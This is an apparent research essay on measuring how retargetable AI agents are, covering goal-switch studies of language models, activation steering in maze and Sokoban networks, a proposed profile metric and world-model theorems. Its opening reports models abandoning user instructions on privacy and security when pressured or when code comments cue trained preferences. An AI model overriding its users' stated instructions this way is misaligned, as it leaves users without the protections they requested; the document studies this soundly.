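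GPT-5 mini obeyed the instruction to keep personal details when there were no such comments, but violated it almost every time when there were. It rarely violated the opposite instruction, to protect personal details, with or without the comments. When it was told to favour speed over security, its violation rate rose during the run and reached 100 per cent by the ninth request. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse on privacy, and abandoned the instruction to protect personal details when it was under pressure.

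Prompting therefore doesn't work equally well for every goal. An agent may follow an instruction that agrees with its training more reliably than the opposite instruction, even when both are equally short and easy to carry out. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, so the size of this effect for ordinary goals is unknown. A fair test set $G$ would still need some goals that conflict with the agent's training.

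### Newer models and changing requests

Tack and colleagues' main experiment, from July 2026, tested how well models perform when a user changes the request during a conversation. Every conversation ended with a task from an existing test, so the researchers could compare the model's answer with the one it gave when the task was presented alone. This comparison removes the effect of differences in difficulty between goals. The table adds a constructed $R$ for GPT 5.5, which assumes that a model still working on the previous task would never solve the final one.

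| Task | On its own | After two task switches | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 99% | 87.5% | 0.88 |
| Database queries | 80% | 65% | 0.81 |
| Search questions | 65% | 62% | 0.95 |
| Software repair | 86% | 82% | 0.95 |

GPT 5.5 had its lowest raw score on search questions, but it lost more competence on database queries. The losses on search and software repair were three questions out of 100 and two bugs out of 50, so they could easily be due to chance. Changing two details of a request, such as the city for a restaurant booking, did much less harm than switching tasks, and lowered the maths score by only two points.

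The new task always shared some details with the old one, so the model had to keep part of the earlier conversation and ignore the rest. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right 96 per cent of the time after two changes of detail but only 82 per cent after two task switches. Restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries after task switches from 65 to 75 per cent, still below 80. Losing track of the goal therefore explains some of the drop in performance, but the earlier conversation seems to interfere even when the goal is clear.

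*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) focuses on requests that users later withdrew or replaced. In the hardest conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 gave fully correct answers to 18 per cent of tasks, compared with 59 per cent when given the final request directly. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 22 and 61 per cent. Conversation length again explained little of the drop. In one comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a direct request, 0.47 for a conversation with changes, and 0.73 for an equally long conversation without them.

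A model can fail in these ways even after giving up its old goal, because it may be less competent at the new one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that models often correctly left out something the user had withdrawn, and that a common mistake was putting a new value in the wrong place.

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models as web agents, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the most recent in these studies. The researchers added or replaced requirements when an agent reached a particular stage of its task, such as seeing a list of flights. The models met every requirement in only 28 to 43 per cent of tasks.

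The changes themselves may not have caused most of these failures. In 30 tasks where the user only added requirements, the researchers compared adding them gradually with stating them all at the start. Across all five models, scores improved in 32 per cent of cases, fell in 28 per cent and stayed the same in the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol did better on average with gradual requests and Opus 5.5 did worse. None of these requests replaced an earlier goal, so the comparison doesn't measure how easily the models abandon one.

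Coding agents still have difficulty returning to an earlier goal. In *Switch-SWE* (November 2026), Chang, Ma and colleagues interrupted each software task with work on four others, then had the agent finish the original. Success rates fell by 11.5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5 to 41.5 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5 to 38 per cent. The agents still had their unfinished code, but their records of the five tasks were mixed together. An add-on that picked out the relevant history and kept a summary of each task eliminated the loss for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so that model's loss came from the mixed record rather than an inability to do the work.

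An agent's work on earlier tasks can also leave it with faulty assumptions. *No Reset* (2026) studied agents that write small scripts and can reuse them in later tasks. Scripts that assumed a fixed number of pages of results succeeded in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 87 per cent for scripts that checked whether they had all the results.

### A useless key and a map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from 2025, in text mazes. It did equally well when the mazes were rotated or reflected, but it picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. The researchers also built mazes with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same mazes without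 the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in games. The instructions also explained the symbol for a key, which may have made it seem important. In either case, cues in the text other than the written goal affect what the agent does. A test of redirection should include such cues, since an agent can appear perfectly obedient in a maze that contains only its goal.

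Their classifiers, which read the model's activations, help to distinguish errors caused by distraction from errors caused by poor perception. The better of two types identified about 70 per cent of maze squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent were optimal on the map the classifier recovered. Some of these moves would be optimal on that map by chance, because an open maze often has two optimal moves out of four. In the mazes with the most walls, the share was 37 per cent.

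Another classifier predicted the model's next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it also predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards. The activations therefore contained traces of a short plan as well as a rough map, but these tests can't show that the model used either.

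### How much a short prompt changes

Most of these studies measure retained competence in some form. Few test a broad range of goals, and none measures the size of the instruction that redirects the agent.

| Study | Date | Goals tested | Measure of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | May 2025 | Profits and low emissions | Drift from a baseline run |
| Menon and colleagues | March 2026 | Two in trading, two in a hospital | Drift, or adoption of the new goal |
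| Saebo and colleagues | March 2026 | Three pairs of opposed instructions | Share of requests with a violation |
| Tack and colleagues | July 2026 | Four kinds of task | Success against the same task alone |
| Zhang, Cao and colleagues | September 2026 | Six kinds of task | Success against a direct request |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | October 2026 | Web tasks | Share of requirements met |
| Chang and colleagues | November 2026 | Software repair | Success against uninterrupted work |
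| Arghal and colleagues | 2026 | Places in a maze | Share of optimal moves |

An instruction is a small intervention when measured in bits. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token instruction takes at most $20 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 332$ bits, compared with about 23,000 for the smallest Craftax transplant. The instruction in the trading tests also doesn't list which shares to buy, so the agent must come up with the plan itself.

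Even a one-line instruction can affect the network's activations at every later position and in nearly every layer. This may be why copying GPT-OSS-20B's activations changed its moves only when the copying covered every layer. Changing an agent's goal with a short prompt is therefore no evidence that the network stores the goal in one small, replaceable part, as Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search would require.

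The sentence giving the new goal may also be only part of the intervention. Some agents changed course fully only after further explanation, a repeated reminder or an add-on that reorganised their history, so a measure of the intervention's size should include these too. None of the studies looked for the shortest instruction that works. A simple first step would be to compare prompts of different lengths on the same goal switch, with the earlier conversation unchanged.

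Even a very short prompt may only select something the model has practised. Investing, maths and software repair are common in training text, and developers often train models on maths and programming directly. None of these studies shows that its goals were absent from training. A low score could also reflect lack of effort, which Everitt and colleagues' measure separates from inability. And because a prompt doesn't change the weights, any preferences from training remain and can resurface when something in the text triggers them, as happened with GPT-5 mini when code comments mentioned privacy.

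## Combining the three quantities to compare agents

Each of these language-model studies used its own goals and its own measure of competence, so readers can't tell from their scores which agent is easiest to redirect. A fair comparison requires fixing the environment, the test set $G$, the reference agent for each goal, and a budget (the largest intervention allowed) before anyone edits an agent. An evaluator can then plot the share of goals each agent reaches at a given $R(g)$ against the size of the intervention.

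This plot is a construction, not a published measure, but people who test optimisation software use a similar one. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) describes the data profile, which Moré and Wild proposed in 2009. It gives the share of test problems that a program solves to a set accuracy within a given amount of computation. For retargetability, goals replace the problems, retained competence replaces accuracy, and intervention size replaces computation:

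$$P(b,\rho) = \frac{1}{|G|}\;\#\bigl\{\, g \in G : R_e(g) \ge \rho \ \text{ for some edit } e \text{ of size at most } b \,\bigr\}$$

Here $b$ is the budget, $\rho$ is the required competence, and $R_e(g)$ is the retained competence on $g$ after edit $e$. If some goals matter more than others, their total weight replaces the count.

The formula allows any edit up to size $b$ because a larger edit can do worse than a smaller one. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot-control model completed 71 per cent of its tasks without an edit. A strong constant edit meant to change the height of its movements cut the completion rate to 27 per cent, and one meant to change their speed cut it to 2 per cent. Someone with a large budget can still choose a small edit, so the curve never falls as $b$ increases.

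Fixing the reference agent in advance also matters. An older plot, the performance profile, scores each program relative to the best one in the comparison. *Best practices* warns that removing the best program can reverse the order of two others.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a yes-or-no property, telic-controllability, that is close to the combined profile. An agent has this property if it can reach all its goal states through policy changes within a KL limit. This amounts to checking whether the curve has reached 100 per cent at one budget. The unit matters, though, because redirecting a route planner takes only a few bits but could exceed a KL limit.

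### Three invented agents on one grid

Suppose we compare three agents on a small grid with walls. The numbers are invented. Every agent starts in the bottom-left square, and a trip succeeds if it ends on the target within 60 moves. The reference agent is an optimal policy, which always succeeds. We exclude any square where an unedited agent ends up, which leaves 100 targets. This makes $V_0$ zero for every agent and target, so $R(g)$ is the share of trips that succeed.

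The route table stores routes to 20 of the squares. Selecting one takes five bits, and sending the agent to any other square requires writing a new route at two bits per move. The planner runs A* on an accurate map and needs seven bits to specify a target. The corner-seeker is a network trained with the reward always in the top-right corner. An experimenter redirects it by raising activations that track the reward, and this works best for squares near its usual route. With a larger budget, the experimenter can adjust more activations.

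| Agent | Required $R(g)$ | 10 bits | 30 bits | 60 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route table | 0.5 or 0.9 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Corner-seeker | 0.5 | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Corner-seeker | 0.9 | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Planner | 0.5 or 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The planner beats the corner-seeker at every budget and at both levels of competence. The planner reaches every square, so no choice of goal weights can reverse this.

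Whether the corner-seeker or the route table ranks higher depends on the budget. The corner-seeker reaches more squares at 10 bits, and the route table reaches more at 60. At 30 bits, the ranking depends on the required competence. The corner-seeker is ahead if it must succeed on half the trips, but behind if it must succeed on nine in ten. The route table catches up only because a larger budget lets the experimenter write in the whole plan, so its perfect score at 60 bits is not evidence that it can plan.

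Weighting the goals can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose the 20 squares stored in the route table account for 70 per cent of requests, and the corner-seeker reliably reaches 8 of them and 32 of the other 80. At 10 bits and a required $R(g)$ of 0.9, the route table then covers 70 per cent of requests, and the corner-seeker covers $0.4 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 30 = 40$ per cent.

### When a single index is defensible

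A single index can safely be used to compare two agents when one is at least as good as the other on every goal at every budget. In that case, any index that gives higher scores for wider range, higher competence and smaller edits ranks the two agents in the same order.

Stochastic dominance is a weaker condition, requiring only that one agent's share of goals is at least as high as the other's at every level of competence. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) notes that a dominant agent also has a higher average score. *SACHI* (2026), which compares methods for training cooperating agents, adds that the dominant agent wins under any rule that always values a higher score more. But these results treat all goals as interchangeable. In the grid example, the corner-seeker is ahead at both levels of competence at 10 bits, but falls behind when we weight the squares by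 demand.

Dominance is also uncommon. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that the curves often cross at several points on benchmarks with many tasks. Their ranking of algorithms on 55 Atari games depended on whether they used the median or the average of the middle half of the scores.

If the curves cross, someone can still justify using a single number if they know their budget, required competence and goal weights. A warehouse owner who will only ever send 10-bit commands, for example, can read one value off the profile. Without that information, any index depends on arbitrary choices. At a required $R(g)$ of 0.9, averaging across the three budgets in the table puts the route table ahead of the corner-seeker by 60 per cent to 48. If we leave out the 60-bit column, the corner-seeker leads by 45 per cent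 to 40.

Multiplying the parts has a similar problem. RoboSteer, the test in *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (2026), scores models that generate movements. It multiplies the basic quality of a movement by how well the movement meets each added requirement. This makes sense if a movement that misses one requirement is useless. But a model that scores 0.9 on quality and 0.5 on a requirement gets the same 0.45 as a model that scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on the requirement, so the index doesn't show that the second model is much easier to steer.

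### Failed edits and the lower bound

A working edit proves that someone can redirect the agent, but the experimenter may miss other edits that would also work. Measured retargetability is therefore a lower bound, and it tends to rise with the experimenter's skill.

Poupart and colleagues' gridworld shows how large the gap can be. The unedited agent took the upper route 43 per cent of the time. Three existing steering methods left this between 41 and 49 per cent, while PGS raised it to 82. Someone who had tried only the existing methods would have concluded that steering hardly affects this agent. (Part of the difference may come from location, because PGS edited two layers and the other methods only one.)

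Even agents designed to accept new goals can do better than their standard scores suggest. Zero-shot agents, including forward-backward ones, use a fixed formula to turn a reward into a list of numbers, $z$. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, kept the policy networks of four such systems frozen and searched for a better $z$ by trial and error. Performance rose by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. The search adjusted only hundreds of numbers, compared with millions in the policy networks, so the networks could already produce the better behaviour, but not with the $z$ that the formula gave. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, likewise attribute some of the shortfall to how $z$ is chosen, not to the limits of the pretrained model. But Sikchi and colleagues' search needed practice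 with the new reward, and that practice counts towards the size of the intervention.

Deciding when to stop looking for better edits is hard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the same problem in tests for dangerous capabilities, where there is always another way to improve a model's score. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out the opposite risk, that heavy fine-tuning gives the model abilities it didn't have before. A reasonable compromise is to allow the same number of attempts, training examples and hours of computation for every agent, and to plot the best result anyone has achieved as a separate curve.

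In some cases, the agent itself probably limits retargeting. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, steered frozen robot policies by blending their actions with those of a second network that received the new goal. In a maze task, neither the frozen policy nor any of the blends ever reached the target. This doesn't prove that no edit would work, because their main method deliberately keeps the robot close to its original behaviour.

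### Difficulty, tuning and access

Two agents' curves are comparable only if their goals are equally hard. Hossain and colleagues tested three goals in each of four robot settings. Blending helped in four of these twelve cases, made no clear difference in five and hurt in three. In those three, the goal mainly rewarded speed and the robot was already close to its top speed. With so little room for improvement, $R(g)$ is unreliable, and a test set with many such goals would make any method look poor.

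*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a test in which language models rewrite texts. The test draws starting points and goals evenly from a space of text properties, such as length and reading difficulty. It then divides each overshoot or undershoot by the size of the requested change, and measures unwanted side effects separately.

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) rules out impossible goals by asking people to prompt a model into reproducing an image it has already generated. A failure therefore can't mean that the model is unable to make the image. But each model gets its own set of goals, so the method is better suited to studying one agent than to ranking several. To compare agents, one could use only goals that all of them have reached at least once by some means.

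Tuning an edit on the test goals inflates its score, even if the edit does nothing. Suppose an unedited warehouse robot reaches the packing table on 30 per cent of trips and a specialist on 90 per cent. If someone tries ten useless edits for 20 trips each, the best of them will succeed by luck on about 46 per cent of trips on average, giving it an apparent $R$ of 0.27. The combined profile uses the best edit for each goal, so it is especially prone to this error unless the evaluator chooses edits on one set of trips and scores them on another.

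Mini and colleagues adjusted the strength of their maze edits to increase the retargetability they were measuring, which inflates the result. The inflation is probably small because they adjusted only one number for each kind of edit. Poupart and colleagues guarded against this inflation much better by using separate sets of chess puzzles to build their edits, set the strength and test the result. Agarwal and colleagues found that choosing the best scores can even reverse a ranking. The published results for CURL, an algorithm for learning Atari games, relied on maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored a rival algorithm, DER, in the same way, its results were far above CURL's.

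Agents also differ in where an experimenter can intervene. The planner has a slot for its destination, the route table has no activations to edit, and a language model accepts written instructions. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that it may be unclear which methods are fair to use on a very different architecture. It therefore helps to compare the agents twice, once with the same kind of access to every agent and once with the best access each agent offers. Both comparisons should include changes to the input, since the maze network responded more strongly to cheese on the target square than to edited activations.

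### Nearer targets for frozen planners

Whether an agent reaches a goal can depend on how the experimenter supplies it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aim Short to Reach Far* using LeWM, a world model that turns an image into a code of 192 numbers and predicts how a short sequence of actions will change the code. Their planner samples 300 sequences of five actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted codes are closest to the code of the goal image, and samples new sequences near those. After 30 rounds, it carries out the resulting sequence and plans again.

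This method fails when the way to the goal first leads away from it. Liu and colleagues prove this with an agent that moves along the curve $y = x^2$ from $x = -1.5$ towards a goal at $x = 2$. At the start, its squared straight-line distance from the goal is

$$(-1.5-2)^2 + (2.25-4)^2 \approx 15.3$$

The furthest the planner can get in five actions is $x = -0.875$, which increases the squared distance to 18.7. Every smaller step forward also increases the distance, so the planner never moves, even though its predictions are perfect.

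The remedy, Anchored Planning, changes the planner's target and leaves the world model frozen. It searches recorded trips for a stretch whose first image resembles the current one and whose last image resembles the goal. The planner then aims for the image five actions into that stretch. The table gives average success on four tasks: moving a cube, pushing a T-shaped block, moving a jointed arm, and travelling between two rooms. Goals were 100 to 150 actions away, and displaced starts came after five extra actions.

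| How the agent chose its actions | Recorded start | Displaced start |
|---|---|---|
| Search, aiming for the final goal | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Search, aiming for a nearby target from a trained network | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Search, aiming for a nearby target from a recorded trip | 59.8% | 55.1% |
| Replaying recorded actions without the world model | 83.0% | 65.6% |
| Using the world model to choose among recorded actions | 83.8% | 72.3% |

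On all four tasks, two rounds of search with a nearby target did better than thirty rounds with the final goal as the target. An evaluator who had only increased the number of rounds might have blamed the world model for failures caused by the choice of target. Liu and colleagues conclude that success on such tests measures the choice of target as well as the quality of the predictions.

The nearby targets are a much larger intervention than a single goal image, though. The planner gets a new target every five actions, so a trip of 150 actions can take 30 targets, or 5,760 numbers instead of 192. Because this total grows with the length of the route, the targets probably supply part of the plan. Replaying the recorded actions also worked, which suggests that the records contain much of the solution. But when the planner searched for its own actions, it received only images from the records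 and had to work out the actions with the frozen model. The model's predictions were evidently good enough to reach many goals that the agent had missed. A combined profile should place this result at a larger budget than the single goal image and count the recorded trips as part of the intervention.

### What a published measurement should report

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing setup unless it comes with the methods used to draw out the ability. The same is true of retargetability. Poupart and colleagues recommend reporting the gain in the desired behaviour together with the KL divergence, the effect on the original task, the variation between runs, and the cost of storing and running the edit. A comparison between agents needs more than that:

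- the environment, every goal in $G$ with its weight, and which goals were held out
- the reference agent, and $V_0$, $V_{\text{ref}}$ and $R(g)$ for each goal, including goals that the evaluators dropped
- the location of each edit and its size in at least two units, such as bits and KL divergence, along with any extra networks, recorded data or intermediate targets it relies on
- every method tried, including those that failed, and the effort spent on each agent
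- which goals and runs served to choose the edit, and which served to test it
- the redirected agent's scores on its old goal and on unrelated tasks
- the full curves, with a margin of error and the individual results behind them

The margin of error should cover differences between separately trained agents as well as between trips by the same agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers often train an algorithm five times or fewer, while reliable comparisons of median scores on a set of 26 Atari games would take 50 to 100 runs. Comparisons using the average of the middle half of the scores needed far fewer runs. The maze heatmaps come from a single trained network, so they can't show how much retargetability varies between networks with the same training.

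## What scores would mark general-purpose search

Even a complete set of curves would leave open what kind of process inside the agent produced them. No published test sets a score above which an agent must contain general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, a process that returns a good plan for any goal from a broad range. The four candidates below are constructions, each based on something that general-purpose search should make possible:

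- competence on held-out goals equal to competence on trained ones
- an intervention that stays the same size as the plan gets longer
- one location in the network where an edit can set any goal
- success on goals made of many steps

A useful threshold would be hard to reach without search and easy to reach with it.

### Held-out goals and stored answers

Equal competence on both groups of goals is too weak a threshold by itself, because an agent that fails at every goal would meet it. The threshold also needs a minimum score in each group, such as an $R(g)$ of 0.9.

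A large enough lookup table passes any finite test of retargetability. Suppose a robot in a warehouse of 100 squares stores which of four moves is best for each combination of current square and target. Its table has 10,000 entries of two bits each, and with those 20,000 bits the robot would reach every square without planning.

An evaluator can rule out stored answers by drawing goals at random from a family too large to store. Suppose the robot has to visit a given set of squares by a nearly shortest route. With 100 squares, there are $2^{100}$ such sets, or about $10^{30}$, far more than any network could store answers for. An agent that could handle only 94 per cent of them would succeed on all 50 of 50 randomly drawn sets less than 5 per cent of the time.

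An agent can handle a large family of goals without general-purpose search. There are ten billion ways to ask the robot to visit five squares in a stated order, but the small table covers them all, one leg at a time. The required competence also has to be higher than a rule of thumb can achieve, since always going to the nearest unvisited square gives a tolerable route for many sets of squares.

A low score on held-out goals is weak evidence that an agent does not search. MuZero searches explicitly at every move, but it could still score low because its model is least reliable for the unfamiliar actions that a new goal may require.

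### Short edits and single locations

If the edit needed to redirect an agent to a held-out goal stays short as the plan gets longer, that is evidence that the agent supplies the plan. One can test this by redirecting the agent to held-out target squares 10, 20 and 40 moves away and plotting the size of the smallest edit that works. Some growth is acceptable on larger maps, because doubling the number of squares adds one bit to each square's address.

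The requirement that a single location work for all goals comes from Wentworth's expectation that trained networks will probably contain a slot for the goal. But an agent can have such a slot without searching. The route table's slot is the number that selects a route, and a forward-backward agent accepts every reward through its list $z$. An agent could also search without having a slot that anyone can find, because its network could spread the goal over many layers. Meeting this threshold therefore shows that an agent is easy to redirect, but not that it searches.

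### Sourbut's least-squares objection

Random draws from a large family rule out lookup tables but not formulas. Oliver Sourbut raised this problem in the comments under johnswentworth's post, where he pointed out that the definition of general-purpose search seems to include matrix inversion for least squares, which he considered importantly different from search.

Least squares finds the choices $x$ whose results come closest to a desired outcome $b$, when a matrix $A$ describes how choices affect outcomes:

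$$x = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top b$$

To see how this can produce plans, take a constructed example in which a cart stands still at the zero mark and receives two pushes, one second apart. The first push gives it a speed of $u_1$, so it travels $u_1$ metres before the second push changes its speed by $u_2$. It is then at position $u_1$ and moving at speed $u_1 + u_2$. Inverting this relationship gives

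$$u_1 = \text{position}, \qquad u_2 = \text{speed} - \text{position}$$

Stopping the cart at the 3-metre mark requires pushes of 3 and −3, and having it pass the 5-metre mark at a speed of 2 requires pushes of 5 and −3. The formula handles infinitely many goals, and new goals are no harder than familiar ones. Each goal is specified by two numbers, entered in the same place, and would still take only two if the plan had a hundred pushes. The cart's controller therefore meets the first three thresholds without evaluating any alternative plans.

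Sourbut would call this method a powerful heuristic and reserve "search" for processes that make proposals and weigh them. A person who solves a least-squares problem notices what kind of problem it is, recalls matrix inversion, judges that it will work and applies it. This involves weighing even with only one proposal, because the person would have looked for another method if the matrix had been too large to invert. Sourbut allowed that Wentworth's phrase "fairly broad range" might exclude the formula, and he thought the two of them probably agreed about which processes exist.

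Scores for range and competence can establish general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, provided the range is broad enough, because his definition doesn't specify the internal operations. They can't establish it in Sourbut's sense, because a formula could get the same scores as a search.

The difficulty extends beyond carts to forward-backward agents, which also apply a fixed formula to each new goal. They resemble least squares more than A* because training does the work of planning before anyone specifies a goal.

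### The world-model theorem

Of the four thresholds, success on goals made of many steps has the strongest theoretical support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is reliably good at such goals, its policy determines an accurate model of its environment. Their proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of an action's outcomes in a given state never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, receives its goal as an input and never chooses at random.

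The simplest goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. These sub-goals can form a sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, and a goal may allow a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 80 per cent, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

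Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and $\hat P$ an estimate worked out from the agent's choices. For any $n$ above 1,

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a sticky door opens on half of all pushes, and a robot handles goals of depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1. The error is then at most $\sqrt{0.5/45} \approx 0.105$. The table gives this upper bound for the same door at other depths and failure rates.

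| Failure rate $\delta$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 11$ | $n = 51$ | $n = 501$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.745 | 0.236 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 2.236 | 0.707 | 0.316 | 0.100 |

Limits of 0.5 or more are uninformative, because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. But even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate at a depth of 501. Rare events are an exception, since if the door opened on 1 per cent of pushes, the limit at $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$ would be 0.021, and the agent might treat an opening as impossible.

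The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose the robot will push the door ten times. Turning left first commits it to at most $r$ openings, and turning right commits it to more than $r$. If the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, the chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent and of at most seven is 62 per cent. A perfect agent therefore turns right when $r$ is 6 and left when $r$ is 7. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.64 and 0.74. More pushes narrow this range, and a higher failure rate widens it. Each push counts as two sub-goals and the first turn as one, so a depth of 51 allows 25 pushes.

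One-step goals can't provide this evidence. Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent must achieve its goals immediately after its first action, it can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

### The experiment and later versions

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then offered them choices between goals with depth settings from 10 to 600. The average error of the recovered model was 0.171 for the least experienced agents at the shallowest setting, and 0.031 for the most experienced at settings of 200 and above. For the least experienced agents, greater depth barely reduced the error, which never fell below 0.155. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method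 still worked well on average.

By design, each of these agents learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to choose its actions. The experiment is good evidence that an outsider can recover an agent's model from its behaviour. It provides no evidence that an agent built without a model will acquire one, a claim that only the proof supports.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state. The failure rate must be below one half, and the limit on the error becomes

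$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

where $m$ is the number of tries and the goal depth is $2m+1$. For the door that opens half the time, with the same depth of 51 and failure rate of 0.1, this gives about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

The goals in the extension refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This limits how well the extension applies to a robot that receives its goals as camera images.

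No imperfect agent can succeed at every depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *World Models in Pieces* for agents that always make the same choice in a given state for a given goal. The reason is that small losses multiply. If a step reduces an agent's chance of success by 1 per cent relative to a perfect agent's, then on a goal that repeats the step 100 times, its chance is 37 per cent of a perfect agent's. A threshold for long goals therefore has to specify a depth.

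Lu and colleagues prefer to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, since an agent may know some parts of its world well and others badly. For the same door, depth and failure rate, their limit is about 0.043. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar world but can't be used to explore an unfamiliar one.

### A world model without a search

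The theorem concerns what an outsider can work out from an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. You could learn a lot about a country's roads from a printed table of the fastest routes between all its towns, but looking up a route in it involves no planning. A table that listed the right action for every goal up to depth $n$ would likewise determine the probabilities in the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The term "world model" is loose enough to blur this distinction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a plain action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

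A table for long goals would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the goals in the proofs are easier than their length suggests, and a short formula is enough for the hard part. In Cifuentes's version, the best strategy after the first action is to move at random, because there is no deadline and a random walk always eventually returns to the door. The agent only has to reason about its first action, when it decides which outcome is likelier.

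The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment chose which outcome to aim for by comparing two probabilities. Suppose a door opens on 60 per cent of pushes, and an agent can aim for either 20 openings in a row or 10 failures in a row. The probabilities are $0.6^{20} \approx 0.00004$ and $0.4^{10} \approx 0.00010$, so it aims for the failures. One such comparison settles a goal with about 40 sub-goals. Success on goals like these is good evidence that an agent knows about the world but poor evidence that it searches. A better test would use goals whose steps interfere with one another, so that an early mistake can ruin a later step.

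### Planning in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle of this kind. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so a single push may make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied the internals of a network called DRC that plays it well. The network has no built-in model or search, but it runs its three main layers three times before every move.

Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained classifiers to predict from the network's activations where the agent would go and which way it would push each box. The predictions formed connected routes and became more accurate when the network had extra time before moving. In levels with a short route and a long one, the team then edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to direct it towards the first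 square of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, compared with about 30 per cent for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of trials. Since the team marked only the start of the long route, the network must have computed the rest.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict at least 90 per cent of the agent's box moves 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent often walks in circles before touching a box. When they made it wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of these circles disappeared, so the agent was probably using them to gain time to plan.

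Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network stores its plan in 59 of 96 channels. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. The network's weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the team multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level, which is strong evidence against memorised solutions.

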